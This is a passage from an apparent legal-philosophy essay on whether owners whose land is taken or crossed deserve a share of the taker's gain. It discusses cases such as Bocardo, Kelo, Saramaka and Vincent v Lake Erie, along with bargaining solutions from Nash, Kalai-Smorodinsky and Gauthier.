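A case about farmland in Wales shows how much money the rule can involve. Developers were building a barrage across Cardiff Bay that would flood mudflats where protected birds fed, so the government promised to create new wetlands elsewhere. A public authority took 225 acres of farmland for them. The owners said the land was worth £4,500 an acre for farming and £13,000 as a nature reserve, but £28,000 because the barrage could not go ahead without it. In *Waters and others v. Welsh Development Agency* (2004), the House of Lords refused to consider the £28,000 figure. By the owners' estimates, this cost them £15,000 an acre, or almost £3.4 million.

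Lord Nicholls reasoned that when Parliament gives an authority the power to take land, it can't intend the authority to pay more than the owner could have obtained if the power did not exist. But if the authority had still needed the wetlands and had no power to take them, the farmers could have bargained for part of the barrage's value. The lower figure follows only if we disregard the barrage as well as the power. Lord Nicholls disregarded both because he thought owners should get a fair equivalent for their land and no more. This assumes that a share of the gain would be more than fair, which is the point in dispute.

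He also recognised that the rule can treat neighbours unequally. When a court counts more land as part of a project, more owners lose an increase in value that people just outside it keep. But if the court draws the boundary too narrowly, the public pays prices inflated by its own investment. He thought Parliament should decide how to balance these interests.

The rule still allows owners a share of some gains. In a 1955 case that Lord Nicholls discussed, the War Office was renting a property and used its compulsory powers to buy the freehold. A freehold is usually worth more to the tenant than to anyone else, because the tenant can combine it with the lease. If an outsider would pay £10,000 and the tenant £14,000, a friendly negotiation might end at £12,000. The Court of Appeal based its award on such a negotiation, and Lord Nicholls thought paying less would have been "most unfair". The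 extra value did not depend on any public project, since any tenant would have had a reason to pay for it.

The UK Supreme Court's *Star Energy Weald Basin Limited and another v Bocardo SA* (2010) concerned a gain that was harder to classify. The top of an oil field lay about 2,800 feet under a Surrey estate owned by a company called Bocardo. Oil companies drilled three wells diagonally into the estate from a site outside it, without asking. Bocardo did not own the oil, because Parliament had given it to the Crown in 1934, and the drilling did not harm the estate. The trial judge still awarded Bocardo £621,180, or 9% of the oil revenue, plus 9% of future revenue. The Court of Appeal cut this to £1,000.

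The UK Supreme Court upheld the £1,000 by three votes to two. The companies could have asked a court for the right to drill, and Lord Brown held that Bocardo should get only what it would have received if they had. He thought it bizarre to suppose that Parliament, having taken the oil without compensation, meant landowners to have "a fair share of the spoils". The two dissenting judges replied that the land had its special value before anyone planned the wells, because it lay above the highest part of the oil field. One of them, Lord Hope, would have applied the 9% only to the additional oil that the companies got by drilling there.

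In the Kentucky cave case, by contrast, Lee's side received a third of the profits, although that trespass did no damage either. But Edwards could not legally force Lee to agree, while the drillers could have forced Bocardo to accept the wells, though they never used that power. This distinction makes sense as a reading of the statute, but, as with the London flats, it does not explain why the power to compel someone should remove her claim to a share. A defender of the rule might add that landowners do not create the value of a railway or an oil well, but the War Office's landlord did not create the tenant's special interest in the property either.

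### When market value is less than full compensation

Market value can also leave the owner worse off than if the taking had never happened. Suppose a road authority takes the neighbour's field for a season to store gravel. As in the farmer's case, using the field is worth $100 to the taker, and the neighbour would accept no less than $40 for it. Similar fields rent for $25.

| Measure | She receives | Her position | The authority's gain |
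|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $25 | $15 worse off | $75 |
| Full compensation | $40 | no worse off | $60 |
| Half of the surplus | $70 | $30 better off | $30 |

Owners often value their land at more than its market price, because those who value it at less tend to sell it or rent it out. The neighbour could have got $25 for her field at any time, but kept it. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court told juries to ignore an owner's reluctance to part with land that specially suits his own use. It defended market value as a practical standard, because courts can check prices more easily than what a field means to its owner.

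Market value also leaves out some losses that courts could measure. Kanner (2011), in *"Fairness and Equity," or Judicial Bait-and-Switch*, imagines two people who own identical pieces of land. One relocates easily, while the other can't and loses a good deal of money. Both would receive the same market-value compensation. Kanner quotes Judge Posner, who acknowledged in 2010 that just compensation, defined in this way, "is less than full compensation". The Supreme Court has called the shortfall part of "the burden of common citizenship", but Posner pointed out that this states a conclusion without giving a reason for it.

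Some owners do better in practice. In *Eminent Domain, Inc*, Lehavi and Licht (2007) describe how New London, Connecticut, sought land for hotels, offices and shops beside a new Pfizer research centre. Susette Kelo refused to give up her house, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Kelo v. City of New London*. After a public outcry, the city still paid her $442,155, over $319,000 more than the house's appraised value in 2000. Neighbours who had settled earlier complained that the city was rewarding holdouts. Lehavi and Licht also report Nicole Garnett's argument that payments often exceed market value once we count the relocation help that statutes provide.

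But these extra payments may not go to the people who lose most. Lehavi and Licht cite Patricia Munch's study of land that the government acquired in Chicago between 1962 and 1970. She found that owners of cheap properties systematically got less than market value, while owners of expensive ones got more.

A bonus on top of market value is therefore not necessarily a share of the gain. Thomas Merrill has proposed paying owners 150% of market value in suspect cases, such as when they value their land unusually highly or when private interests may be behind the taking. The neighbour would get $37.50 for the season, $2.50 less than full compensation, so the bonus would only make up part of the loss. An owner who would have accepted $25 would get $12.50 of the surplus.

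### Proposals to give owners part of the gain

Some American scholars think owners should get part of the value that a project adds. The National Academies Press survey, which cites law up to 2013, found no case in which a court had awarded owners such a share. Judges usually ask what the owner has lost, because the taker's gain may be unrelated to that loss.

This reasoning is more persuasive for a public road than for a private shopping centre. If the authority takes the neighbour's field for a road, she can at least drive on it, but if it hands the field to a developer, the developer may keep most of the benefit. Lehavi and Licht give the example of Detroit, which spent more than $200 million acquiring and preparing a neighbourhood for a car factory, then transferred the land to General Motors for about $8 million.

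Serkin and Krier (2004), in *Public Ruses*, would let the government transfer land between private owners but change what it pays. They propose different payments depending on whether the public benefits:

- If a project mainly serves private interests but brings the public some benefit, the court would value the land using the government's own economic forecasts. A city that predicted a large rise in value would have to pay accordingly, which would discourage it from exaggerating.
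- If a transfer looks like a mere gift to a private party, the owner would receive compensation based on the gain. If the developer's gain from the field was $100, she could get as much as $100. The city would then have no reason to take it unless the public also benefited.

The second payment could give the owner the entire surplus, and Nozick would object to that as a general rule for exchanges. But Serkin and Krier defend it as a way to test whether a taking does any good. A tax on the developer would test this just as well, so there must be a further reason to pay the owner, such as her ownership of land the project requires.

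Lehavi and Licht propose a payment that depends more directly on ownership. They accept that a city must sometimes force people to sell, because a single owner could otherwise block a project that needs a hundred plots. Under their scheme, the city would transfer the land to a special corporation. Each former owner could choose either market value or shares in the corporation proportional to the land they contributed. The corporation would auction the land to developers or negotiate a sale, pay the proceeds to its shareholders and then dissolve. The government would get about 5% of the shares for its part in assembling the land.

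Suppose ten people own equal plots worth $10,000 each, and a developer buys the combined land for $250,000. If we ignore the corporation's costs, the government gets $12,500 and each owner who chose shares gets $23,750. The developer keeps whatever the land is worth to him above $250,000. Nozick preferred actual negotiation to an estimate. This arrangement comes close to that because the developer has to negotiate a real price, although individual owners can't refuse to take part.

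The shares can still fall short of full compensation. An owner who would not have left her home for less than $30,000 would be $6,250 worse off, even though she would receive more than twice its market value. Lehavi and Licht concede that a share in the New London project would probably not have satisfied Kelo. Someone who wants owners to get a share of the gains should therefore make up the owners' losses before dividing what remains.

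Some countries let owners keep part of the land. In Germany, a city can pool the plots in an area, lay out streets and return smaller plots to the owners. If it divides the land by size, it may keep up to 30% for public purposes without paying for it. An owner who started with 1,000 square metres worth €100 each might get back 700 worth €200 each, which would raise the value of her land from €100,000 to €140,000. Claeys defends state-sponsored land assembly in the United States where it secures "average reciprocities of advantage", which roughly means that the owners all gain from the limits placed on one another. This idea gives owners a claim to benefit from the project but doesn't determine how much. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, offers a rule for dividing the gains.

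Takings may produce smaller gains to share than governments predict. Levine Schnur and Wagner found no significant growth in jobs or in the number of businesses after American takings for economic development. A developer may still profit from such a project. But if courts used a city's forecasts to set the owners' share, taxpayers could pay owners for public benefits that did not occur.

### India's sharing rules

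India has put some of these ideas into law. The Parliament of India's *Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement* (2013) aims, according to its preamble, to make the people affected "partners in development" and leave them better off than before.

The statute requires large payments on top of market value. For rural land, the authorities multiply the market value by a factor of between one and two, then double the result. The owner of a field worth 100,000 rupees can therefore receive up to 400,000. These payments may more than make up for the owner's loss, but they don't depend on the project's gains. Owners of equally valuable land could receive the same amount whether it was taken for a barely useful road or a very profitable mine.

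Other provisions do depend on the gain. If the new owner resells the land within five years without developing it, the former owners receive 40% of the increase in its value. Suppose a public body pays 1 million rupees for some land and sells it undeveloped two years later for 3 million. The former owners get 800,000 of the 2 million increase. But if the body keeps the land and builds on it, they get nothing under this provision, however valuable the site becomes. The rule seems aimed mainly at officials and companies that use compulsory purchase to speculate in land.

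When the government takes land to build a town, it must also offer 20% of the developed land to the families who owned the original plots. Families who accept pay what it cost to acquire and develop that land, so they gain if it is worth more. A company can also offer its shares in place of up to a quarter of an owner's cash compensation, but the owner can refuse. An owner who accepts gains only if the shares turn out to be worth more than the cash he gave up.

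### Peoples who live on the land

The clearest international rules on sharing benefits protect indigenous and tribal peoples. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 169 on their rights in 1989. If a state keeps ownership of the minerals or other resources on their lands, Article 15 requires the government to consult them before it allows anyone to explore for or extract those resources. They are also owed a share of the benefits "wherever possible", and fair compensation for any damage.

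Article 15 therefore treats a share of the benefits separately from compensation, as Nozick's definition does. Suppose a mine makes a profit of $1 million and destroys fishing worth $40,000 to the people who live beside it. They can claim the $40,000 even if the mine later fails. They can also claim part of the profit, and could do so even if the mine had done no damage. But the words "wherever possible" make the claim to profit weaker than the claim for damage, and the article does not specify the size of the share.

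Under Article 16, peoples who have to move should get land at least as good as the land they lost, or money if they prefer it, and full compensation for any loss or injury. The article does not mention a share of the project's gains. So a people who stay beside a mine have an express claim to some of its benefits, while a people who move to make way for a road do not, although they may have lost more. One explanation is that Article 15 concerns people who will go on using the land and living with the mine's effects. This is a reason to let them participate in the project, but it hardly shows that people who lose their land completely deserve less.

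In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treated a share of the benefits as part of compensation itself. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled along the Suriname River. The government had let companies cut timber and look for gold on their territory without properly consulting them. Suriname had not ratified Convention 169, but it was bound by the American Convention on Human Rights, which requires "just compensation" when a state deprives people of their property. The court held that for the Saramaka this included a right to a reasonable share of the benefits from projects that restricted their use of their land and of the resources they needed to survive.

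"Just compensation" therefore meant something quite different to the Inter-American Court than it did to the US Supreme Court in *Miller*. The Inter-American Court's main reasons were that the Saramaka owned their territory under their own customs, even though Suriname did not recognise their title, and that they depended on it to survive as a people. A market price would be a poor measure of its loss, because they could not buy another ancestral territory.

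Survival is a strong reason to limit what a state may do. The court held that for large projects with a major impact on the territory, Suriname had to get the Saramaka's consent as well as consult them. But the need to survive doesn't by itself explain why they should share in a company's profits. If a mine left the rivers clean and the forest intact, the Saramaka could carry on as before without receiving any money. Their claim to a share is easier to explain by their ownership of the territory the company needs to use.

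The court did not specify what percentage would be reasonable. It ordered Suriname to pay $75,000 for material losses, including the timber that companies had removed, and to put $600,000 into a development fund for the Saramaka to compensate for their other harm. It did not calculate either sum as a fraction of the companies' profits.

The dispute over gold somewhat resembles Bocardo's case, because both the Saramaka and Bocardo owned land that someone else had to pass through to reach a mineral they did not own. The Saramaka had not traditionally depended on gold, and Suriname's constitution assigned mineral resources to the nation. The Inter-American Court still held that they should share in the benefits of mining it, because the mines would affect rivers and other resources that they did need. Bocardo's estate was unharmed, so the Saramaka had a much stronger claim to compensation for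 damage. The British court treated the state's power to compel access as a reason to refuse Bocardo a share, while the Inter-American Court made a share one of the conditions for Suriname to use such a power at all.

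## When might restoration be enough?

Bocardo received no share of the oil because the drillers could have obtained a legal right to cross its land. In an emergency, people may use a stranger's property without going through a legal process, and on the usual view they owe only for the damage they cause. If that is right, it is sometimes fair for the person who crosses a boundary to keep the whole gain.

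### A ship in a storm

On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of 50 miles an hour. No tug could reach her, so the crew kept her tied up, replacing ropes as they broke. The waves threw her against the dock until the storm ended on the morning of the 29th. Judge O'Brien (1910), in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.*, agreed that the crew had acted prudently. But they had saved the ship by keeping her where she damaged the dock, so he held the shipowner liable "to the extent of the injury inflicted", which a jury put at $500.

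The shipowner paid the dock's owners none of the ship's value, but they had not asked for any. They had sued for $1,200, which the Minnesota Supreme Court described as damage to their wharf. The judges never had to consider whether the owners were due a share of the ship's value, so the case is weaker evidence against requiring one than it first appears.

The hiker who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard is in a similar position. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, argues that the hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it, and owes compensation for the window, the food and the furniture for the same reason that people must repay debts and return what they borrow. Feinberg also thinks it fitting for the hiker to express gratitude and regret, but does not suggest that the owner has a claim to any of the benefit. This fits the comparison with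 debt, since someone who borrows $100 and makes a fortune with it still owes only the $100 and any interest he agreed to pay.

One reason to deny owners a share of the gains is that they had no right to refuse the crossing. In a storm on Lake Champlain, a family tied their sloop to a private dock, and the dock owner's servant untied it. The sloop was wrecked and the family were hurt. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, Judge Munson (1908) allowed their claim against the dock owner to go ahead. If a dock owner may not untie a boat in a storm, he cannot sell permission to stay, so the boat's owner does not deprive him of a fee by staying.

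In *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, Keating (2005) argues that the emergency extinguished the dock owners' right to exclude the ship. The shipowner had to pay because it would be unfair to save the ship by shifting part of the storm's cost onto someone else. This explains why the payment was $500. If the ship was entitled to stay, the shipowner's only unfair gain came from shifting $500 of that cost onto the dock owners.

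The same reasoning does not justify denying a share to the owners of the London flats, even though they could not stop the later towers. The council took away a power that they were entitled to use. They would have done nothing wrong by refusing to sell their light, whereas a cabin owner who shuts out a freezing hiker acts wrongly. In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), the owner is inside when the hiker arrives and tells her to go away because the cabin is private property. According to the article, he acts impermissibly, even though the hiker infringes his right by coming in. So even if we reject Keating's view that the right disappears, we can deny that the owner may sell his permission for whatever the hiker would pay.

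A dock owner's duty to help a stranger save a ship is less clear when nobody's life is at risk. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, finds no sign that the storm endangered the crew of the *Reynolds*. A witness at the trial thought that, at worst, the ship would have run aground on soft mud. Christie denies that people may use someone else's property over the owner's objection to save their own. If he is right, the dock's owners could have told the ship's owner to pay or remove the ship, and the usual argument for a share applies to them after all.

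### Charging for rescue

Suppose they did have the right to refuse. They could then have demanded almost the whole value of the ship, and many people would call that exploitation. The deal would not be an unproductive exchange in Nozick's sense, because the shipowner would still be better off than if there had been no dock. But courts often reduce prices of this kind. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, describes a towboat master who found a helpless barge and made its crew agree to pay $15,000 for a tow of about a day. The weather was not dangerous, and the normal rate was $500 to $600 a day. The court cut the price to $1,700.

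The towboat's owner still received about three times the normal rate. Shavell explains why it can be useful to let rescuers keep some of the surplus. Tug operators have to search for ships in distress and buy equipment, and they will do too little of both if a rescue pays only its cost. But if they could charge half the value of every ship, shipowners would waste money on precautions such as spare engines to avoid needing a rescue. Shavell therefore thinks the best price is somewhere in between and depends on the circumstances. In another case, a ship had run aground but was not in immediate danger. Its owners compared several bids and agreed to pay $22,000, about a quarter of the ship's value, if the salvors refloated it. The court enforced the full price.

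The owners of a dock do not have to search for ships, so they have a weaker claim to a reward than a tug's owner. But they may have a claim to the ordinary price. If ships normally paid $10 a night to tie up there, the owner of the *Reynolds* could have paid $20 for the two nights as well as the $500. That would give the dock's owners a small part of the gain without letting them profit from the storm. The objection about exploitation rules out a price that reflects the other person's desperation, but not a price he would have paid in calm weather.

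The cabin's owner does not normally rent it out, so there is no ordinary price for the hiker to pay. If the owner rented it for $50 a night, three nights' rent would be a reasonable addition to the cost of the furniture. Otherwise restoration seems to be enough.

### The last owner to sell

Ten people own a plot each, and each would sell for as little as $4. A developer has a project worth $100 that needs all ten plots. Buying them at $4 each would cost him $40, leaving a surplus of $60. He buys nine plots for $36. If those nine are worth nothing to him without the tenth, the last owner can now demand up to $100, because the developer can't recover the $36. At that price he would lose $36 on the whole project. Even if he could resell the nine plots for what he paid, he would pay up to $64 for the last one.

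A developer who foresees this may never buy the first plot. The owners may each wait for the others to sell, and if they all ask for $20, the project would cost $200 and nobody would gain anything. Someone might buy a plot just to be the last to sell. Shavell calls this engineering a holdup. His example is a builder who deliberately uses an expensive method that no other firm knows, then threatens to stop halfway unless the customer pays more. A rule that let the developer take all the plots for $4 each would prevent these problems.

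But so would a rule that made him pay $7 each. The ten owners would receive $70, he would keep $30, and the last owner could not hold out for more. Any fixed price between $4 and $10 would let the project go ahead. The danger of hold-outs is therefore a good reason to replace negotiation with a set price, but not to choose the lowest one.

The example shows that we can't pay every owner what he could have demanded as the last to sell. Once the other nine had sold for $4 each, the last owner could demand the whole surplus of $60, and ten such claims would total $600. Market compensation can't settle the amount either, because here it depends on the order in which people sell. So we need another way to divide the gain among many owners, but it does not follow that they should get none of it.

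A set price can also be too low. Suppose the tenth owner would really accept no less than $20, because she was born in the house. The project would still be worthwhile, with a surplus of $44, but an official may think she is bluffing and pay her $4. In Shavell's cases, a rescuer whose costs are higher than the permitted price can leave the ship, but an owner whose land is taken can't refuse, so she bears the loss from the official's mistake. Setting the price above the officials' estimate of her loss would give her some protection.

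Nozick would not accept an owner's refusal to sell as a reason for taking the land. He considers allowing people to cross a boundary and pay afterwards when getting consent is impossible or very costly for some reason "other than the victim's refusing to agree". His examples include a man who has taken a vow of silence and entered a monastery for six months. Ten owners who live on the site and answer their letters are easier to reach. But bargaining with a thousand owners could cost more than the project is worth, even if all of them were willing to sell. In that case the law has a better reason to set a price for them all, and the price can still include a share of the gains.

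### Who produced the gain?

A defender of restoration may say that the developer thought of the project, found the money and took the risk, while the owners only held the land. If he turns plots worth $40 into something worth $100, the extra $60 seems to be his doing.

Part of this objection concerns how we calculate the gain. If the buildings sell for $1,000 and cost $900 to put up, the gain is $100. The $900 should include a normal payment for the developer's own work and risk, which he receives before anyone divides the gain. The owners do not ask for part of that payment, just as the owners of the cave under Lee's land had no claim on Edwards's hotel.

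The remaining $60 gain required both the project and the site. The land would still be worth $40 without the project, and the developer would have only a set of drawings without the land. So neither side can claim the whole $60 just because its contribution was necessary.

It is also inconsistent to deny the owners a share of the $60 because they did nothing to earn it, but still give them the $40. They may not have made the land worth $40 either. Perhaps they inherited it, and the city grew up around it. If they should get the $40 because the land is theirs, whether or not they earned it, then the fact that they did not work for the $60 is not enough to defeat their claim to a share of it.

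The objection is more convincing when the taker could easily have done without the owner's property. A painter might climb over his neighbour's fence, sit on her hillside for an afternoon and paint a picture that sells for $1 million. If a public hill across the road has an equally good view, he could have painted the picture there and sold it for the same price, so crossing the boundary gained him almost nothing. He should pay for the fence if he broke it, and perhaps a small fee for the afternoon. But if a picture painted from the public hill would have sold for only $900,000, the neighbour's hillside added $100,000, and that is the gain to divide.

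Many developers are more like the painter than they admit, and many owners exaggerate how much a project needs their particular land. Both points concern the size of the surplus. When a site has no good alternative, the developer's ingenuity does not explain why he should keep the whole gain.

### Incentives

A different argument concerns how people will act if they know what they will have to pay. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993, a working paper published in a journal the following year) compares making someone pay for the harm he causes with making him hand over what he gains. Suppose an act would bring someone $1,000 and harm other people by $10,000. If courts measure everything correctly, either rule will stop him, since he would lose $9,000 overall by paying for the harm and gain nothing if he had to hand over the $1,000.

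Courts make mistakes, however. If a court thinks he gained only $950, he keeps $50 after paying, so he will go ahead even if the harm is $200,000. The harm does not affect what he pays. If he had to pay for the harm instead, a court could value the $10,000 harm at half its true amount and he would still lose $4,000. A small mistake about the gain can therefore lead to a very harmful act, while a small mistake about the harm matters only when the gain and the harm are almost equal.

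Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a million people whose possible gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. A court makes people pay only if it judges that the harm exceeds the gain, and people know in advance what mistakes the court will make. Welfare is total gains minus total harms.

| Largest mistake about the gain | Largest mistake about the harm | Welfare if people pay the gain | Welfare if people pay for the harm |
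|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 | $1 | $11.270 million | $16.658 million |
| $1 | $25 | $10.795 million | $15.948 million |

The result assumes that people know their own gains and the harm they will cause, and care only about the average amount they expect to pay. It also assumes that mistakes about the gain and about the harm are independent of each other, and that each kind averages out to zero. When people can predict both kinds of mistake, Polinsky and Shavell show that paying for the harm is better if mistakes about the harm are small enough, but not that it is always better. When people can't predict the mistakes, paying for the harm is better regardless of how large the mistakes about the harm are.

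The farmer's case is different, because his gain of $100 is more than the neighbour's loss of $40. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause, whether or not the act was worthwhile. The farmer would pay $40 and keep $60, so he would use the field. If he had to hand over the full $100, he would have no reason to use it, and the $60 would be lost. Making people hand over their whole gain therefore stops useful crossings as well as harmful ones.

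That is a strong argument against taking everything from the farmer, but a share is not the whole gain. Write *h* for the harm, *g* for the gain and *s* for the fraction of the surplus that goes to the victim. When *g* is greater than *h*, the taker pays:

*h* + *s*(*g* − *h*)

This leaves him with (1 − *s*)(*g* − *h*), which is positive as long as *s* is less than 1. When *g* is less than *h*, there is no surplus, so he pays *h* and loses money by crossing. With a half share, the farmer pays $70 and keeps $30, so he still has a reason to plant. If courts measure accurately, requiring a share doesn't change which crossings are worthwhile for the taker.

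Mistakes about the gain matter. If the court thinks the field was worth $200 to the farmer when it was worth only $100, half of the supposed surplus is $80, and he has to pay $120 in total. If he expects this, he will leave the field alone. With a tenth of the surplus, he would pay $56 and still go ahead. So uncertainty about gains is a reason to keep the share modest. Underestimating the gain is less serious here than in Polinsky and Shavell's comparison, because the taker always pays at least for the harm.

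Requiring a share of the gains can also discourage people from finding better uses for things. Suppose the field is worth $100 to the farmer only because he has spent $45 developing a new crop. Under restoration he comes out $15 ahead, but if he has to give up half of the $60, he loses $15. Shavell similarly worries that a fishing company might not add storage to its ship, because the crew could then threaten to quit at sea and demand more of the profit. A court could deduct the $45 before dividing the gain, leaving each side with $7.50, but it would have to know what the farmer had spent. The farmer could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rent before developing the crop.

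Restoration also creates bad incentives, since the farmer has no financial reason to ask first and the neighbour has a reason to build a fence. Polinsky and Shavell's measure of welfare also treats a dollar as equally good whoever has it. Moving $30 from the farmer to the neighbour leaves the total unchanged, so we can't use their result to decide which of them ought to have it.

### When the people who gain need it more

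Sometimes the people who benefit from a crossing are poor or ill. Suppose the neighbour is rich, and a charity puts up a clinic on her field for a season. Again the use is worth $100 and she would have accepted $40. If the charity gives her half of the surplus, it has $30 less to spend on patients, and she will hardly notice the money. Someone could raise the same objection on behalf of digital minds, if those minds could turn resources into far more well-being than humans can.

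The objection depends on who needs the money. If a wealthy farmer takes a field from a poor widow, her need is a reason to pay her more than $40. Restoration leaves the surplus with whoever crosses the boundary, rich or poor, so concern for the needy does not support it as a general rule.

The $40 in compensation would also do more good for the patients than for the neighbour, so anyone who thinks need outweighs her claim to a share of the gains has to say why it does not outweigh her claim to compensation too. O'Brien accepted that a starving man may take food without guilt, but thought that he should pay for it once he could. English law has sometimes been harsher on owners. Christie describes a case from 1609 in which a passenger on a barge crossing the Thames threw another man's property overboard to save the people aboard. The court held that the owner had to bear the loss himself if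 a storm had caused the danger and the ferryman was not at fault.

Christie agrees with that rule and argues that nobody should have to pay for property he destroys to save a life. It is hard to see why the owner alone should bear a loss that benefits everyone on board. But the rule is at least consistent about need. If the need to save a life overrides the owner's claim to a share of the benefit, it may also override some of his claim for the loss.

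The person who benefits is not always the right one to pay, either. Under two international treaties on salvage that Christie discusses, people whose lives are saved at sea owe their rescuers nothing. The later treaty, from 1989, gives someone who saves lives a share of the payment for saving the ship or its cargo. A government could similarly pay the neighbour out of taxes, so that the clinic keeps its money. If nobody else will pay and the patients would otherwise go without treatment they urgently need, she should probably accept $40. But the situation is then close to an emergency, and the reason to accept is that she ought not to charge for the patients' distress.

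### Crossings that call for no share

Restoration is enough if it would have been wrong for the owner to refuse the use or to charge more than it cost him, and if the payment covers his whole loss. The hiker in the blizzard meets this test as long as the cabin is not normally for rent. He no longer meets it if he stays another week after the storm to save the price of a hotel, because the owner could rightly have turned him away by then. He owes a fair price for that week. The shipowner in Duluth probably owed the ordinary charge for two nights at the dock as well as the $500, unless the dock's owners had a duty to shelter the ship for free.

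Restoration is also enough when the crossing adds nothing to the taker's gain, as with the spark that burns down the shed or the painter who could have used the hill across the road. The farmer's case differs in both respects, because the neighbour could have refused him without doing wrong, and he made $60 that he could not have made without her field. The ten owners may have to sell so that no single owner can block the project, but none would do wrong by asking for more than $4.

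## How large would a fair share be?

Even if the farmer owes the neighbour part of his $60 gain, her part could be $1 or $59. Mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers have proposed formulas for dividing a gain that people can make only together. Several of these formulas give the neighbour exactly half. Their results differ much more when there are ten owners instead of one, or when the takers gain a million times what the victims had.

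### Multiplying the two gains

The American mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He argued that they would agree on the deal with the largest product of their gains. If *p* is the price of the field, the neighbour gains *p* − 40 and the farmer gains 100 − *p*, so the Nash solution is the price that maximises:

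(*p* − 40)(100 − *p*)

| Price | Neighbour's gain | Farmer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41 | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| $50 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| $60 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| $70 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| $80 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

At $60, raising the price by a dollar would add 5% to the neighbour's gain and take 2.5% from the farmer's, so the product of the two gains would rise. At $70, a dollar is the same fraction of both gains, and moving the price either way would make the product smaller.

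Adding the gains would not help us choose a price, because they total $60 at every price in the range. Multiplying them also avoids a problem with measuring welfare. Nash measured gains in utility, a number that represents how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, and one person's units have no fixed relation to another's. In his example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, though this doesn't mean that Bill did better, since their units differ. The product, 60, is the largest that any swap gives. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would double every product, so this swap would still have the largest.

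Nash derived the formula from three conditions, along with the assumption that a person's choice of units makes no difference:

- No other possible deal is better for both people.
- If the possible deals look the same from both sides, the two people gain equally.
- Ruling out deals that the two people would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal they choose.

The proof starts by choosing units in which the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No possible deal then gives them a total above 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one could produce a larger product. We can therefore add imaginary deals to form a larger set that stays the same if the two people swap places and still never offers a total above 2. In that set, the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, removing the imaginary deals does not change the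 answer.

If each dollar is worth the same to a party however many he already has, the field example does not require the whole proof. The possible gains are then all the pairs of amounts that add up to $60, and swapping the parties leaves this set unchanged. The first two conditions are therefore enough to give each party $30, which makes the price $70.

This result depends mostly on the condition about equal gains, which Nash understood as an assumption that the two people bargain equally well. Real farmers and neighbours may not, and for the same reason an American court refused to let a patent owner's expert start from an even split without evidence about the two companies. The assumption is easier to defend as a standard of fairness, because it is hard to see why the neighbour should deserve less for being impatient.

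But the Nash solution does penalise people for some other differences. Suppose the neighbour is poor, so the first few dollars matter much more to her than later ones, and her utility rises with the square root of her gain. She would then accept a sure $15 in place of an even chance of $60 or nothing. If *g* is her gain in dollars, the product is √*g* × (60 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is 20. The price falls to $60, and the farmer keeps two-thirds of the surplus because his neighbour is poor. This is a plausible prediction, since a poor person may well settle for less in a real negotiation when losing the deal would hurt her more. But her willingness to settle for less is a bad reason to think that she *should* get less.

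### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

Nash's third condition is more controversial than it looks. Suppose a law forbids anyone to charge more than $70 for the field. The two would have chosen $70 anyway, so under the Nash solution the law makes no difference. The neighbour now gets the highest price she could legally charge, while the farmer still gets only half of what he could have gained.

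Starting from different conditions, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, arrived at a different solution. Under their rule, each person gets the same fraction of the most he could gain without leaving the other worse off. With *G* for the neighbour's largest possible gain and *H* for the farmer's, the price satisfies:

(*p* − 40) / *G* = (100 − *p*) / *H*

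Without the law, *G* and *H* are both $60, so each person gets half of his largest gain and the price is again $70. The law lowers *G* to $30 and the price to $60. The neighbour then gets $20 of a possible $30 and the farmer gets $40 of a possible $60, which is two-thirds for each.

Whether that is fairer depends on the reason for the limit. If the law exists because high rents are unjust, it makes some sense for the neighbour to receive less when the limit applies. If the limit is an accident, such as a form that has no room for larger numbers, there is no reason for it to cost her $10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not help the poor neighbour much either. Her price would be about $63, a little more than under the Nash solution but still less than half of the surplus.

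In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier reached the same division for two people by comparing what each gives up. The neighbour and the farmer both begin by claiming the whole $60. A person's relative concession is the fraction of his claim that he gives up:

(claim − actual gain) / claim

At a price of $50, the neighbour gives up $50 of her $60 claim, or five-sixths, while the farmer gives up only one-sixth. Gauthier thought rational people would make the largest relative concession as small as possible. At $70 each person gives up half, and at any other price one of them would give up more than half. Barbara Fried notes in *The Puzzling Case for Proportionate Taxation* that Gauthier's principle leads to an equal division of the surplus if each person claims as much as he plausibly could.

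The rules proposed by Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Gauthier all give $70, but their agreement adds little to the simple thought that two people who were both necessary to a gain should share it equally. All three rules treat the parties alike, and in the field case nothing distinguishes the parties except who owned the field. Any efficient rule that treats them alike will therefore give $70.

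### Dividing in proportion to what people already have

Richard Epstein rejects equal division in his book *Takings* (1985). He was mainly concerned with projects such as roads and defence, which people may not pay for voluntarily because they hope others will. Hummel explains in *Epstein's Takings Doctrine and the Public-Goods Problem* that Epstein lets the state force people into an exchange only if it compensates them for the full value of what it takes and divides the benefits among everyone in proportion to their existing wealth.

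If we treat the neighbour and the farmer as the whole of society, and write *S* for the surplus, the rule gives:

price = full compensation + *S* × (owner's holdings / everyone's holdings)

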